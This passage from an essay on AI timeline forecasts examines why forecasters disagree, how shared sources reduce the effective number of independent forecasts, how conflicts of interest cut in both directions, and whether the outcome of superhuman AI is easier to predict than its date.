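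There is some evidence that experts divide over questions like these. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including their unspoken assumptions. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about whether AI threatens human survival, and found that 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other. The guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do now, but not about how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure. However, the study covers only arguments about risk made by guests on one podcast.

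The multiplication can also mislead. It covers only one route to superhuman AI, and scaling up existing methods might work without automated research. If another route has a 5 percent chance of succeeding by the same date when the three links fail, the lower total rises from 17 to 21 percent. Splitting a forecast into many steps also tends to make the event look unlikely. Ten steps with a 90 percent chance each give a total of 35 percent, and few people who make those ten estimates notice how pessimistic the total is. Each estimate also has to be conditional on the earlier steps, so someone who has already assumed that AI research is automated and accelerating should give its spread to other fields a higher chance than it would have today.

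Some disagreements aren't about any of the three links. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because companies may take years to adopt what AI can do.

### Accusations on both sides

Forecasters with short timelines share many sources. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report on Anthropic the biggest single influence on their November forecast, and Patel cites it early in the essay that predicts superintelligence by 2030. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen for help researching and writing that essay. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, including Scott Alexander, who writes about AI forecasters.

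Shared sources make agreement less informative, and a standard formula from statistics shows by how much. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, their average is worth as much as the average of this many independent forecasters:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Six forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 provide as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred would provide only as much as about 1.25. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasters, but it must be high when most of them rely on the same measurements of the same company. It therefore makes sense to treat November's rush of earlier dates as one or two pieces of evidence rather than six.

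This differs from herd behavior, in which people copy one another's conclusions. Tadepalli, for example, moved away from the crowd within weeks of the METR report. Even the AI Futures Project's own members disagree about when TED-AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training and the same data, working in the same organization, often reach very different conclusions.

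Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", meaning that evidence for short timelines seems to move people more than evidence against them. That criticism is hard to apply to the AI Futures Project, which moved its dates later in its December 2025 update. Its April 2026 update was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and its August update hardly changed the dates.

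Metaculus is a better example of forecasts that have moved mostly one way. But a median that keeps moving earlier can also mean that people started with dates that were much too late and corrected them too slowly. Mowshowitz explains many of the November updates this way. The record in Todd's article supports that explanation for 2025 and early 2026. It doesn't rule out an overreaction since then, and Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

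Conflicts of interest are common, but they don't all bias forecasts in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending the most on AI often make the boldest predictions about it. Their spending therefore isn't independent support for the predictions. Companies may also spend heavily only because they fear falling behind. Anthropic's staff have an interest in believing their work matters, and many presumably own shares in the company.

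A forecaster's employer is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it is a poor guide to which way the forecast is wrong. Christiano is on the board of OpenAI's foundation and gives very early dates, but the pause he wants would hurt OpenAI's business. Erdil works for Google DeepMind, which would also benefit from excitement about AI, yet he gives late dates. The AI Futures Project isn't selling AI, but it wants a slowdown, and early dates make a slowdown seem more urgent. Company heads may be an exception, since Todd has measured their record of predicting too early.

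Skeptics face a different criticism, that results keep proving them wrong, and on mathematics it is fair. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given it a 7 percent chance of coming true by December 2027. People who were that wrong about mathematics should be less confident about which other problems AI can't solve.

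But AI's success in mathematics is much weaker evidence about the third link, because most work isn't as easy to check as a proof. Skeptics who expected only small economic effects by now have been right, but that is weak evidence too, since most people with short timelines expected the same thing.

Ord's version of skepticism is harder to test. He argues that whenever AI masters what looked like the last ability it needed, people discover another one it lacks, and that nobody knows how many more they will find. History supports this. For example, AI passed tests of mathematics without being able to edit videos well. But a skeptic can keep naming missing abilities until AI has mastered them all, so the argument can't be proved wrong before then. It justifies wide uncertainty about when AI will surpass humans, but gives little support for any particular late date.

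### Whether the outcome is easier to predict than the date

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares avoid most of the dispute over timing. They think it is hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive but much easier to predict the outcome, just as it is easy to predict that Stockfish will beat a human at chess. The date depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow. Predicting that AI will eventually surpass people only requires assuming that nothing permanently stops progress.

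The forecasts in the table differ much more on when AI will become superhuman at steering outcomes than on whether it will. Erdil and Ord give late medians, but both expect AI to reach that level, and even LeCun wrote in terms of years or decades.

However, the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind is human extinction, and forecasters do not agree about that. LeCun, as Koçak and colleagues summarize his view, expects AI assistants to protect people from hostile AI as spam filters protect them from unwanted e-mail, and expects new discoveries to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how well future AIs will treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. The comparison with Stockfish is less helpful here, because everyone knows what Stockfish's goal is.

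To decide what to do first, even someone sure of the outcome needs a view about when it will happen. Ord advises comparing what projects would achieve as well as how soon AI might make them pointless. If a five-year project would do three times as much good as one that is certain to finish in time, it is the better choice even with a 50 percent chance of becoming pointless before it is finished.
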